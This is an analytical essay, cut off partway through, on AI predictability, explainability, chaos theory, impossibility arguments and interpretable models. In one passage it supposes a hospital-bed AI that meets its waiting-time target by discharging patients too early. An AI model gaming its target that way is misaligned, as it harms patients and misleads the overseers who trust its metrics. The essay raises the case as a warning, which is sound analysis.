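# Whether AI decisions that cannot be predicted or explained are necessary or acceptable in chaotic and highly complex domains

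## What counts as unpredictable, unexplained and chaotic

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems forecast weather, control machines, design devices and advise doctors and soldiers, often by steps that nobody can predict or explain. Engineers call a system opaque, or a black box, when people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. The first question is whether good performance in chaotic and highly complex fields requires unpredictability and opacity, or whether a system that is easier to understand would do as well. The second is when people should accept unpredictable or unexplained decisions from a system that does perform well.

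*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper that proposes forecasting AI performance as its own research field, describes a self-driving car about to leave for the mountains in rain and fog. The passengers have asked for a fuel-saving route and left the rest to the software. They cannot say which road the car will take or how it will drive, but before they get in, they want an estimate of whether it will get them there safely.

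### Predicting actions and predicting outcomes

Predictability of actions means being able to say in advance what a system will do in a given case. Predictability of outcomes means being able to say in advance what result it will bring about, without knowing the steps. Either can exist without the other. For example, a gardener can know that a timer will open a valve at six every morning and still have little idea whether the tomatoes will live.

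*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that for many purposes we need to predict an AI system's outcomes rather than each step it takes. People use AI partly to get outputs they could not have produced themselves, so requiring them to foresee every step would defeat the purpose. The paper proposes building a separate predictor that takes in the circumstances of a task (for a self-driving car, the route, the weather and the state of the car) and estimates whether the system will succeed.

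An average score gives only a weak form of predictability. The paper describes six hypothetical driving systems that all average 62.5% across roads that vary in how winding and how foggy they are. One system's success depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, and another's on the fog. For two others, no simple pattern connects the failures to either factor. An owner whose car fails on winding roads can check the map and stay at home, but an owner whose car fails without a simple pattern can't use the average to decide which trips to avoid.

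The paper concludes from this that people should prefer the more predictable system, other things being equal, which seems right. It also claims that predictability should take priority over performance. The six cars don't establish this stronger claim, because the example assumes they all perform equally well. Suppose one car fails often, but only on winding roads, and another fails rarely, but could fail anywhere. The better choice depends on whether the driver can choose not to travel, which an ambulance driver usually can't.

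Military planners face the same ambiguity with higher stakes. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) examines two words that diplomats use constantly in talks on autonomous weapons, "predictable" and "understandable". He summarizes them as meaning that AI "should do what we expect it to do", and should do it for intelligible reasons. A weapon could meet one of these demands and fail the other. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020), which announced the study, describes "significant ambiguity" about what either word means for an intelligent system. The study considers what level of each property is appropriate "in any given instance of use", which implies that there may be no single threshold for all weapons. According to a summary, *UNIDIR new report on the predictability and understandability in military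 AI*, the study treats the role of each property separately before, during and after use. The timing matters because a commander has to predict what a weapon will do before deciding to launch it, and an investigator needs an explanation afterwards. The summary adds that the study recommends a common taxonomy and standard metrics.

### What an explanation explains

Suppose the car takes the valley road instead of the mountain pass, and a passenger asks why. She could be asking for an explanation of the model, which is how the software turns maps, camera images and traffic reports into a route on any trip. She could be asking for an explanation of this one decision, which is that a fog report pushed the score of the pass below the score of the valley road. Or she could be asking why the decision works in the world. That explanation is about why the valley road is safer in fog, which depends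 on stopping distances and how far a camera can see, and it doesn't involve the route-scoring software.

Researchers in explainable AI mostly try to explain the software. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, distinguish explanations that justify a particular decision from explanations that teach a person what the system will do more generally. A teaching explanation might tell the passenger how much fog it would have taken to change the route. They also distinguish explaining which features the system used from explaining how it came to use them. Their example is an image recogniser on a military robot that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. A map of the pixels that mattered helps a little, but an account of how training produced the error would help much more, since it might show where else the robot will make the same mistake. Sheh and Monteath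 are more modest about explaining events in the world, where people may have good theories of why a company went bankrupt but never truly know.

An interpretable model is simple enough in form that a person can follow how it reaches each output. The standard example is a decision tree, a branching series of questions such as "Is there fog on the pass?" and "Is the valley road open?". A reader can follow both the whole model and each decision, but the tree does not explain why the decisions work. A tree fitted to records of past trips might avoid the pass because of a run of accidents there, even if roadworks that ended years ago caused them. The rule would then be wrong, although a reader could follow every step.

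With an opaque system, engineers usually rely on a post hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards. The method may, for instance, vary the inputs to identify which ones affect the output. But many explanations can fit the same behaviour. Sheh and Monteath compare this to drawing curves through a single data point. Infinitely many curves pass through the point, and infinitely many explanations fit one decision, though only one matches the process that produced it. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the system actually computed, regardless of how convincing it sounds. A user may be unable to tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one.

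They think an unfaithful explanation is sometimes acceptable. If a service robot surprises somebody by going the long way round a building, a plausible account may be all the person needs. But they think it vital to know whether an explanation is faithful or merely plausible when finding faults, predicting behaviour in critical systems or holding someone accountable. They also point out that perfect faithfulness is easy to achieve and, by itself, useless. Anyone with access to a neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, can print out every number in it, and the printout will be completely accurate but impossible to understand. A company could therefore publish everything about its model and the model would still be a black box.

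### Explained but unpredictable, predictable but unexplained

It is tempting to suppose that whoever can explain a thing can predict it, and the other way round. Familiar objects show otherwise.

| | People can explain how it works | People cannot explain how it works |
|---|---|---|
| **People can predict the result** | The pendulum of a clock | A well-tested drug of unknown mechanism |
| **People cannot predict the result** | A double pendulum, after the first few swings | An opaque AI system facing cases unlike any in its tests |

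A double pendulum is one rod hanging from the end of another. A physics student can write down its laws of motion in a few lines, but if someone swings it hard, nobody can predict where the lower rod will be a minute later. Doctors can predict results for some drugs even though no one knows what those drugs do in the body. They know from trials roughly what share of patients will improve, but not which patients.

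Evidence that a decision can be predicted is poor evidence that it can be explained, and vice versa. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a delivery robot that fails to bring a parcel to its destination, and puts more weight on whether anyone could have anticipated the failure than on whether engineers can explain it afterwards. A court hearing a claim about the parcel might well put more weight on the explanation.

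### Chaos as the growth of errors

The double pendulum is what mathematicians call a chaotic system. Such a system follows fixed rules exactly, even though "chaotic" means disordered in ordinary speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) stresses that chaotic behaviour is always deterministic, meaning that a given state of the model has only one possible future. Prediction is difficult because nobody ever knows the state exactly, and in a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially.

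Write δ0 for the size of the error in the first measurement, and δ(t) for the size to which it has grown after time t. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, a review of how errors grow in physical systems, give the standard law, which in its simplest form is

δ(t) = δ0 · e^(λt)

Here e is the constant 2.718..., and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the average rate at which two almost identical starting points separate. The error grows exponentially if λ is positive and shrinks if λ is negative, in which case the rough measurement was good enough.

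The law also gives the horizon, the time T beyond which a forecast is useless. Let Δ be the largest error that the forecaster can tolerate. The forecast fails when the error has grown to that size, so set δ(T) equal to Δ:

Δ = δ0 · e^(λT)

Divide both sides by δ0 and take the natural logarithm, which leaves ln(Δ/δ0) = λT. Then divide by λ:

T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ0)

The horizon is inversely proportional to the exponent λ but changes only logarithmically with the measurement error. Halving λ would double the horizon, while each halving of the error adds only the same fixed amount of time. This is why Boffetta and colleagues describe the horizon as depending only very weakly on the initial error and the tolerance.

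A simple example of chaos is the rule x → 4x(1−x), which turns one number between 0 and 1 into another. It is a version of the logistic map, which biologists have used as a toy model of a population that grows when it is small and starves when it is large. Starting at 0.3, the rule gives 0.84, then 0.5376, 0.9943, 0.0225 and 0.0879. Each step multiplies a small error by the steepness of the curve at that point, which is |4 − 8x|. For these six values, including the initial 0.3, the factors are about 1.6, 2.7, 0.3, 4.0, 3.8 and 3.3. The third step shrinks the error, but the product of all six factors is about 65, close to the 64 that six doublings would give.

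That is no accident of the starting point. *On a generalization of the logistic map* gives the exponent of this map as ln 2, or about 0.69, for almost all starting values, and since e^(ln 2) is 2, the error doubles per step on average. *Discrete dynamical systems with scaling and inversion symmetries* (2026) reaches the same figure numerically by a different method. Putting ln 2 into the formula for the horizon, with 0.1 as the largest tolerable error, gives these results:

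| Error in the first measurement | Steps until the error reaches 0.1 |
|---|---|
| One thousandth | about 7 |
| One millionth | about 17 |
| One billionth | about 27 |
| One trillionth | about 37 |

Each thousandfold improvement in the instrument, which might take decades in a real laboratory, extends the forecast by about ten steps. In a system where an error of one millionth grew by only another millionth at each step, the forecast would hold for about 100,000 steps. If the instrument were a thousand times better and the error grew a thousand times more slowly, the forecast would hold for about 100 million steps.

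This map has a closed-form solution, sin²(2^n · arcsin √x0), which gives the value after n steps directly from the starting value x0. The formula doesn't make long-range prediction any easier, because the 2^n doubles the initial error n times, exactly as the step-by-step calculation does. People probably understand this map as completely as any system, but they still cannot predict its value after fifty steps from any ordinary measurement.

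Over a long run, the value spends about a fifth of its time below 0.1 from almost any starting point. So chaos rules out predicting the exact state at a distant moment, but it can still be possible to predict how often different states occur.

The formula for the horizon applies only while the error is small, because exponential growth cannot continue when two numbers between 0 and 1 can never be more than 1 apart. This confinement is part of what chaos means. The rule x → 1.1x also magnifies errors exponentially, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it as an example of a system that is not chaotic, because the values keep growing and never return. A chaotic system stretches small differences and repeatedly folds the results back into the same region. The exponent is also strictly an average over infinite time for infinitely small errors. Much of the review by Boffetta and colleagues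 covers cases where neither condition holds, as in turbulent fluids and weather forecasting, and cases where the forecaster's equations are slightly wrong.

### Noise, change and opponents

People call several other kinds of trouble "chaos", and they call for different remedies.

Random noise is one source of unpredictability. No measurement of a radioactive atom, however precise, lets a physicist predict when it will decay, whereas more precise measurements of a chaotic system extend the forecast a little. Chaos and noise can look the same from outside. By the measure of predictability, Boffetta and colleagues count both chaotic and purely random systems as highly complex, and they treat telling chaos from noise in recorded data as an important problem in its own right.

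Some fields also keep changing as shopping habits, diseases or road layouts change, whereas the rule 4x(1−x) is the same at every step. Researchers call it distribution shift when the cases a system meets in use differ from those in its training and testing, as when a driving system trained on dry roads meets snow. Sharper sensors may not solve the problem, because the system has no experience of snow.

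Opponents who adapt are even harder to predict, because they change in response to the system. Once a bank's software begins to catch one kind of fraud, the fraudsters try another, whereas a better weather forecast doesn't change the storm. Being predictable is also a weakness against an opponent, which is why good poker players randomise some of their bets.

Complexity is a separate property. A domain is complex when it has many interacting parts and nobody can derive good answers from a few rules. Drawing up a national railway timetable is complex but need not be chaotic. The planners can know the tracks and trains exactly and still face far more combinations than they could examine. The logistic map is chaotic but follows a very simple rule. A battlefield is probably both complex and chaotic.

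Chaos is a property of the system being predicted and opacity is a property of the tool, so a chaotic world does not by itself require opaque machines. For the logistic map, the best possible forecaster is the one-line rule itself, which anybody can read, and a black box given the same measurement could not predict any further ahead. If opaque systems have an advantage in real fields, it must come from something else, most plausibly complexity, since the data may contain patterns too numerous or too tangled for a person to write down.

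### Four views

Some people think unpredictable and opaque decisions are unavoidable, because a system that outperforms human experts in a complex field will do things they did not expect, by steps they cannot follow. Others reply that interpretable models are good enough, and that they perform about as well as black boxes for many of the most important decisions. A third group thinks people may rely on a system without knowing how it works if validation shows that it is reliable. Validation means measuring the system's performance on cases it was not built from, under the conditions of intended use. A fourth group thinks explanations are needed however accurate the system is, because people are owed reasons for what others do to them and because someone has to answer for the result. These views can overlap. Many people believe both that opacity is unavoidable and that testing makes up for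 it, and a person could think interpretable models are good enough for courts but inadequate for weather forecasting.

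## The view that surprise and opacity cannot be avoided

An AI system that beats human experts at chess or circuit design must make some choices that the experts would not have made. People who think surprise and opacity are unavoidable start from this observation, and a few have tried to turn it into a proof.

### The argument from superior ability

The most direct attempt comes from a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently predict" which actions a smarter system will take, even if they know its goals. His proof concerns a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person:

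1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict every decision of the superintelligence.
2. Then she can make the same decisions herself, by doing whatever she predicts it would do.
3. That makes her as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition no person is that smart, so the supposition is false.

The argument also works within a single field. Anyone who could foresee every move of the best chess program could play those moves and match its results. The world champion cannot match the best programs, so he cannot foresee all their moves. Yampolskiy adds that the developers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could predict that it would play to win but not what it would do at each turn.

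The second step depends on an unstated time limit. A program is a list of instructions, so a person with the code and enough time and paper could work out every move by hand. This would take far longer than any chess clock allows, so she would still be a weaker player than the program. The proof therefore rules out only prediction by an unaided person in the time available.

The proof also concerns *every* decision, so it establishes only that a person will get at least one wrong. It does not establish how many she will get wrong or how much those errors will matter. A club player can guess many of a grandmaster's moves, such as the obvious recaptures, and still lose because of the few she misses. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance. He suggests measuring unpredictability by how far an observer has to revise her beliefs after seeing what the system did.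 He also offers the rule of thumb that surprise grows with the gap in intelligence, but he reports no measurements to test this. He quotes a passage that counts against the rule, from Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI safety. According to the passage, a system less competent than a person overall could still be unpredictable if it searches among options that people find hard to think about.

If the proof works, it applies equally to a system whose every line of code is open to inspection, so it does not support the claim that good systems have to be black boxes. Deep Blue searched through possible continuations and scored the resulting positions by rules that its engineers had largely written. They understood this method well but still could not predict its next move.

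### Predicting the result without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues in *Belief in Intelligence* that believing Kasparov is a highly intelligent chess player helps him predict who is likely to win, but not which moves Kasparov will make. Yudkowsky can only guess the move that looks strongest to him, and he would guess the same move for a lesser grandmaster.

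Chess players have a formula for this. The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, converts the difference d between two ratings into the stronger player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If the players have equal ratings, d is 0 and the expected score is 0.5. A gap of 200 points gives about 0.76. For a gap of 800 points, −d/400 is −2, and since 10^(−2) is 0.01, the expected score is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Over a hundred games, the stronger player should score about 99 points. Someone who doesn't know how a knight moves can make this forecast, because it uses only the results of earlier games. Yampolskiy's proof doesn't apply to predictions of outcomes like this one, and he quotes with approval Yudkowsky's remark about "the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes."

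A reader in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, objected that there is nothing special about this, since people can predict that about half of many fair coin tosses will be heads even though they can't predict any single toss. Another reader, commenting on *Belief in Intelligence*, used a pinball machine to point out a difference. Someone who knows how likely the ball is to go left or right at each pin can calculate that it will reach the bottom, but predicting that Kasparov will win also requires knowing that he is trying to win.

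This matters a great deal outside chess. The rules of chess define winning, but the goal of a system that manages hospital beds is whatever its training has produced, and its owners may be wrong about what that is. A forecast of outcomes is therefore reassuring only if it covers the outcomes people care about. The owners might correctly predict that the system will shorten waiting times but miss that it does so by sending patients home too early, because nobody thought to measure that. Yampolskiy similarly writes that many paths lead to any desirable result and that most of them have bad side effects.

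People can often predict limits on what an AI will do as well. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, considers a novice playing against a powerful chess program. She can't imagine every move it might make, but she knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. Yampolskiy collects other examples. The physicist Michael Nielsen argues that the laws of physics exclude some futures however clever machines become, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects economic reasoning to predict some of the behaviour of competing superintelligent agents. Arbital's example is that no amount of intelligence will turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents.

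Yampolskiy nevertheless concludes that unpredictability will make "100% safe AI an impossibility" forever. This doesn't follow from the proof. A heater that cannot go above 25 degrees won't overheat a room, even if nobody can predict its exact temperature. The conclusion also requires the premise that people cannot establish such limits for a capable system.

### Programs that no general method can predict

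Yampolskiy does mention two results that could supply this premise. The older is Rice's theorem. In 1953, the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, such as ever opening a certain valve. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which either all programs have or none do.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier result that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the answer. The program would run forever if the answer was "finishes" and finish immediately if the answer was "runs forever", so the checker would be wrong either way. An essay in Edge's *What Scientific Concept Would Improve Everybody's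 Cognitive Toolkit?* (2011) gives a human version of this argument, that if you could predict your own actions, you could deliberately do something else.

Suppose somebody had a method for telling whether any given program will open the valve. They could take any program, disconnect it from the valve, and add a last line that opens the valve. The new program would open the valve if and only if the original finishes. They could therefore use the method to determine whether any given program finishes, and Turing showed that no method can do this.

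Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but an engineer usually needs an answer about one program, and she can choose which program to write. Suppose she is writing the software for a drug pump, and its last line replaces any dose above 10 millilitres with 10 millilitres. She can prove from that line alone that the software never orders more than 10 millilitres, even if the rest is a neural network that nobody understands. Any checker she has will fail on some programs, but she can refuse to use those programs.

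Yampolskiy quotes a principle, named after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, that fits this way of working. Anyone who designs an agent smarter than herself has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the agent will do. She can still base her approval on a proof. But a proof that the dose will never exceed 10 millilitres doesn't establish that the dose will be right for the patient, which depends on facts about the patient's body that aren't in the code.

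The other result is the physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility. Astronomers can calculate where a planet will be in a thousand years without calculating its position on every day in between. Wolfram argued in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that many processes allow no such shortcut, so finding their state after a million steps takes about a million steps of computation.

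His favourite kind of example is a row of black and white cells. Under a rule he numbered 30, each cell's new colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. If the left neighbour is white, the cell turns black when either it or its right neighbour is black. If the left neighbour is black, it turns black only when it and its right neighbour are both white. Starting from a single black cell, the middle cell goes black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and continues without any obvious pattern. Nobody has found a shortcut for computing its distant values or proved that none exists.

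This is a different obstacle from chaos. The logistic map of the previous section is chaotic but has a closed formula as a shortcut, and prediction fails because nobody can measure the starting value exactly. Under Rule 30 the starting row is known exactly, but prediction is slow because the only way to get the result seems to be to run the rule. Running software in advance is often a good way to predict its output. A hospital can feed a patient's record to a copy of its system on Monday and find out what the system will recommend on Tuesday, provided that nothing changes in the meantime and the system doesn't draw random numbers. Nobody can do this with the atmosphere, or with software whose future inputs nobody has yet, such as the software in a self-driving car that will meet other drivers.

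Irreducible processes can still have provable limits. Under Rule 30, black can spread by only one cell per step, so one can tell without running the rule that after a thousand steps no black cell will be more than a thousand places from the start. Yampolskiy also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld's finding, from similar systems of cells, that some irreducible processes become predictable, and even reducible, when described coarsely, without the small details.

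The Edge essay draws a much stronger conclusion, that "every aspect of the world is fundamentally unpredictable", because there are too few shortcuts to predict all conceivable processes. But we can't infer much about the processes people care about from a count of all conceivable ones. Most conceivable strings of letters are gibberish, for example, but people still write readable books. Similarly, engineers who need a system with provable limits will not pick a program at random.

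### The case against complete explanations

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, a companion to his paper on prediction published three weeks earlier, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that advanced systems will make some decisions for which no explanation is both fully accurate and comprehensible. He limits this claim to advanced systems and accepts that a program for noughts and crosses is easy to explain.

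He gives the example of a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages based on a hundred facts about each applicant. A report listing all hundred facts and all the network's weights would be accurate but useless to the applicant. The lender could report only the one or two most important facts, but the others also contributed to the decision, and the result might have been different without them.

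An explanation that leaves out 98 facts can still be accurate. Suppose the lender checks and finds that with this applicant's income, the network would have refused the loan whatever the other 99 facts had been. Then "your income was too low" is short and entirely accurate, although it describes very little of the network. The difficulty is still real, and it is worst when ninety facts each tipped the decision slightly and no short statement of this kind is true.

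Yampolskiy then argues more generally that a useful explanation must be shorter than the complete model but keep everything relevant to the decision. He therefore treats explaining as a kind of lossless compression, which shortens a file in a way that lets the original be recovered. No compression method can shorten every file. For example, there are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so at least one of the eight cannot have its own shorter code. The same holds at any length, because there are 2^N strings of N digits and only 2^N − 1 shorter ones. Yampolskiy concludes that some decisions have no short and exact explanation.

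The count shows that some strings cannot be shortened, but it doesn't show that any real decision corresponds to one of them. Yampolskiy partly anticipates this objection when he writes that an AI system could restrict itself to decisions it can explain, but would then make worse decisions. That is true only if the best decisions lack short explanations. His own chess example suggests otherwise, since a program can explain sacrificing its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in twelve moves. A person can check this and see why the move is right. This explains why the move works, but not how the program found it.

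Yampolskiy also appeals to Kurt Gödel's theorem that in any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic, some true statements have no proof. He matches decisions with mathematical statements and explanations with proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation. He concedes that the matching need not preserve what the decisions are about, which seems to defeat the argument. Hotel rooms could be matched with mathematical statements in the same way, and Gödel's theorem still wouldn't apply to the rooms.

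His simplest and best point is that people read slowly and forget quickly, so an explanation can be too long for anybody to take in. Engineers can in principle rewrite any neural network as an enormous tree of "if" statements, and he grants that people could read each line without understanding the whole. But he gives no reason to think that systems that perform well must have explanations that long.

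### A lower limit on the length of an explanation

In the mathematical preprint *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove that four conditions can't all hold at once: the task is complex, the AI system performs well, the explanation of the system is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful. Nobody has a mathematical definition of interpretability, so they use the explanation's length instead. A sufficiently long explanation is certain to be hard to understand, though a short one may be too.

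The theorem connects three quantities, and it is convenient to measure all of them in bits. A bit is one binary digit.

The first is the complexity of the right answers. For a question x with right answer y, the conditional Kolmogorov complexity C(y|x) is the length of the shortest computer program that prints y when given x. The string "01" repeated a million times has very low complexity, because a one-line loop will print it. The results of a million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints them can be much shorter than the list itself.

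For each question, the system assigns a probability Q(y|x) to the right answer. Suzuki and Wang call 1/Q(y|x) the perplexity, and the system's loss is the logarithm of the perplexity. If the system gives the right answer a probability of one eighth, the perplexity is 8 and the loss is 3 bits. If it is certain of the right answer, the loss is zero.

The last is the length of the explanation. Suzuki and Wang count a text e as a completely faithful explanation of what the system does with a question if a fixed program can calculate from e, to any precision, the probability that the system gives to each possible answer. |e| is the number of characters in the text, and L is the largest number of bits that a character takes. L is 7 for ASCII, the basic set of English characters.

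Using E for the average over the questions and right answers that occur in practice, the theorem is:

E[−log Q(Y|X)] + E[L·|e| + 2·log(L·|e| + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y|X)] + c

The first term is the average loss, since −log Q = log(1/Q). The term with the factor 2 is small, about 40 bits for an explanation of a million bits. The constant c depends on the programming language and on the program that reads the explanations, but it is the same for all AI systems and all questions. Apart from these small terms, the average loss plus the length of the explanation must be at least the complexity of the right answers.

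In outline, the proof has Alice send Bob the right answer to a question they can both see. She first sends him the faithful explanation, from which his computer calculates the probability the system assigns to each answer. She then sends the answer in a code that gives more probable answers shorter codewords. With a well-chosen code, the codeword for the right answer has about as many bits as the system's loss. Bob can recover the answer from the explanation and the codeword, so together they amount to a program that prints the right answer when given the question. They therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does so.

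Suppose the shortest description of a machine's design, given the specification, is 1,000,000 bits long, and the system's loss on the design is 100,000 bits. Ignoring the constant, the explanation has to supply the remaining 900,000 bits, or about 128,600 characters at 7 bits each.

Suzuki and Wang cite an average reading speed of 238 words a minute, at 4.6 characters a word. At that speed, a person could read 128,600 characters in about two hours, but the explanation would fit in that length only if every character carried a full 7 bits of information. Claude Shannon estimated that ordinary English carries only about one bit a letter, so an explanation in readable prose would need roughly 900,000 characters and take about fourteen hours to read.

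Real models are far larger. Suzuki and Wang consider a language model with seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and allow 8 bits for each. The list of parameters, together with the code, is a completely faithful explanation of the model, and it is 56 billion bits long. Someone reading day and night at the speed above would get through about 4 billion bits a year and finish in fourteen years. This doesn't prove that no shorter explanation exists, since the list could contain a lot of redundancy. The theorem is useful because it sets a minimum length for all explanations, including ones that nobody has thought of. Suzuki and Wang also point out that when the theorem requires a long explanation, that explanation can't be merely repetitive, like the million repetitions of "01", because a short program could then replace it, which the theorem rules out.

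### Which decisions the limit affects

Suzuki and Wang conclude that public institutions should assume that explanations of AI will never be completely faithful. Their definitions support a narrower conclusion, which they do not draw.

Many of the decisions that people most want explained are yes-or-no decisions or choices from a short list. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to grant a loan or release a prisoner on bail, one of two tiny programs, "print yes" or "print no", will print the right answer, however difficult the decision is. The complexity of the answer is therefore at most a small constant, and the theorem places no useful minimum on the length of the explanation. The same is true of a choice from a short list, since a doctor choosing among fifty diagnoses needs fewer than six bits to name the right one.

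An explanation that is completely faithful in Suzuki and Wang's sense can be worthless to the person who asked for it. For one loan application, the text "refuses with probability 0.93" meets their definition because it gives the probability of each possible answer, but it does not tell the applicant why. Suzuki and Wang note that their framework can include a system's internal states by treating them as part of its output. The output then becomes long and the limit can apply again, but the complexity now includes the workings of the system as well as the difficulty of the task, so a needlessly complicated system would make its task look complex.

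The limit also affects single long outputs, such as a detailed engineering design or a long document. It can affect short decisions too, when one explanation must cover many of them. A million loan applications can be treated as one long question, and the million correct decisions as one long answer. If the shortest program that prints all the correct decisions from the applications is 300,000 bits long, and the model's total loss is 100,000 bits, then a single text that faithfully explains the model's behaviour on all of them needs about 200,000 bits, or some 28,600 characters. A lender could therefore explain any one refusal in a sentence and still be unable to give a short, complete account of its policy.

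Complexity doesn't always lengthen the explanation, even for a million decisions. The results of a million coin tosses have a complexity of about a million bits, but the best possible forecaster, which always gives heads a probability of one half, also has a loss of a million bits. Subtracting the loss from the complexity leaves nothing for the explanation to cover, and "it always gives one half" is a complete explanation. Only the patterns that a model captures add to the minimum length.

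The same reasoning applies to the logistic map. A forecaster that applies the map's one-line rule to a rough measurement will have a large loss after fifty steps, but its forecasts can still be explained in one line. The theorem matters in fields where even the shortest recipe for good answers is long, perhaps because those answers depend on many particular facts, as they seem to in translation.

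The theorem can't explain why a program that plays chess or Go has to be opaque. A very short program could play either game perfectly by following every possible continuation to the end and choosing a move that leads to the best result. No computer could finish the calculation, but Kolmogorov complexity doesn't take running time into account, which Suzuki and Wang acknowledge as a limitation of their work. By this measure the best moves in chess and Go are simple, even a million of them together. If opacity is unavoidable in a program such as AlphaGo, whose 37th move in one game against the Go champion Lee Sedol astonished expert commentators, the reason must involve the time that a calculation takes.

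Nobody can calculate which real tasks have long recipes, because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable in general. Suzuki and Wang see little hope of computing their version of it for a practical task. They hypothesize that tasks like writing text are complex enough for the limit to matter, and their evidence is that programs wrote text badly until very large models came along. This evidence is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out a much shorter recipe that researchers haven't found. The shortest faithful explanation of a seven-billion-parameter model might be nearly as long as the model or a thousand times shorter.

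The theorem also applies only to completely faithful explanations. Suzuki and Wang leave for future work the questions of how to measure a partial explanation's faithfulness and whether similar limits apply to it. For now, they recommend explaining the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for the purpose at hand. A partial explanation, such as the statement that an applicant's income was too low for the other facts to matter, can be exactly right about the part it covers. Suzuki and Wang also mention that people who can accept worse performance could replace the complex model with a simpler one whose complete explanation is short enough to read.

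## The view that interpretable models are good enough

A simpler model can make decisions that are just as good. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that when a decision can keep someone in prison or affect their medical treatment, people should use a model they can understand instead of building a black box and then trying to explain it. Rudin is a computer scientist at Duke University who has worked on predictions for courts, hospitals, lenders and power companies. She writes that she has not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, but that one could exist.

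Her claim is mainly about tabular data, where each row is a case and each column is a meaningful fact, such as age or income. She writes that there is often no significant difference in performance between neural networks and much simpler models on such data.

Rudin calls a model interpretable if its builders have restricted its form to make it useful to someone or consistent with what experts know. For example, a lender might force the predicted risk to rise with the number of missed payments. Rudin thinks no single definition fits every field, but for data in tables she often relies on sparsity, meaning that the model has few variables or rules. Sparsity helps because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

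An interpretable model is its own explanation, so nobody has to worry about whether the explanation is faithful. Rudin also describes more mundane advantages, using the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person, and its owner keeps the formula secret. The score ignores how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know they have to allow for that themselves. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance (1 − 0.99^130) of containing at least one mistake, compared with about 3% for a form with three entries.

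A readable model can also help people correct the data. Rudin's team tried to predict electrical failures under the streets of New York from dispatchers' notes and from cable records that went back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed dataset, the team's algorithms performed within 1% of each other. But the power company's engineers could read the simpler models, and their comments helped the team find mistakes in the data. Correcting these mistakes improved the predictions significantly.

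She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law forbid black-box models wherever an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker version would only require companies to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. She doesn't expect companies to offer interpretable models voluntarily, because it is hard to charge for a model simple enough to fit on an index card.

### Predicting arrests and defaults

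Rudin's best-known example is a list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS found in records from Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
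4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises the error rate plus λ times the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. The algorithm can rule out most lists without trying them, because trying every possible list would take far too long. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

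Rudin reports that these rules and COMPAS have similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms on the Florida data. The rules are also much easier to criticise. Anybody can see that they predict the arrest of a 19-year-old man with a clean record because of his age and sex alone, and his lawyer could object to that in court.

The comparison is weaker evidence against complex models than it looks. Rudin distinguishes models that are too complicated to follow from models that are secret, and she thinks COMPAS is only secret. Experts designed it without any standard machine learning algorithm, and its documentation suggests that people could follow it if its owner published it. So the Florida result is evidence that 130 questions and a secret formula added no accuracy, but it doesn't show whether a neural network would have done better. Two more relevant studies, which Rudin also cites,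 found that standard machine learning methods and interpretable ones predicted reoffending about equally well, for many definitions of reoffending and many types of crime.

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest in which entrants had to build a black box to predict which borrowers would default, and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues entered an interpretable model instead and won a prize. Their additive model scored each fact about an applicant separately and added up the scores, so an applicant could see how much her debts had counted against her. According to Rudin, interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on the contest's data, although the organisers had not expected that anyone could build one.

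### Many good models

Rudin argues that when a great many models fit the data about equally well, some of them are probably simple. She doesn't claim that courts and credit markets themselves follow simple laws.

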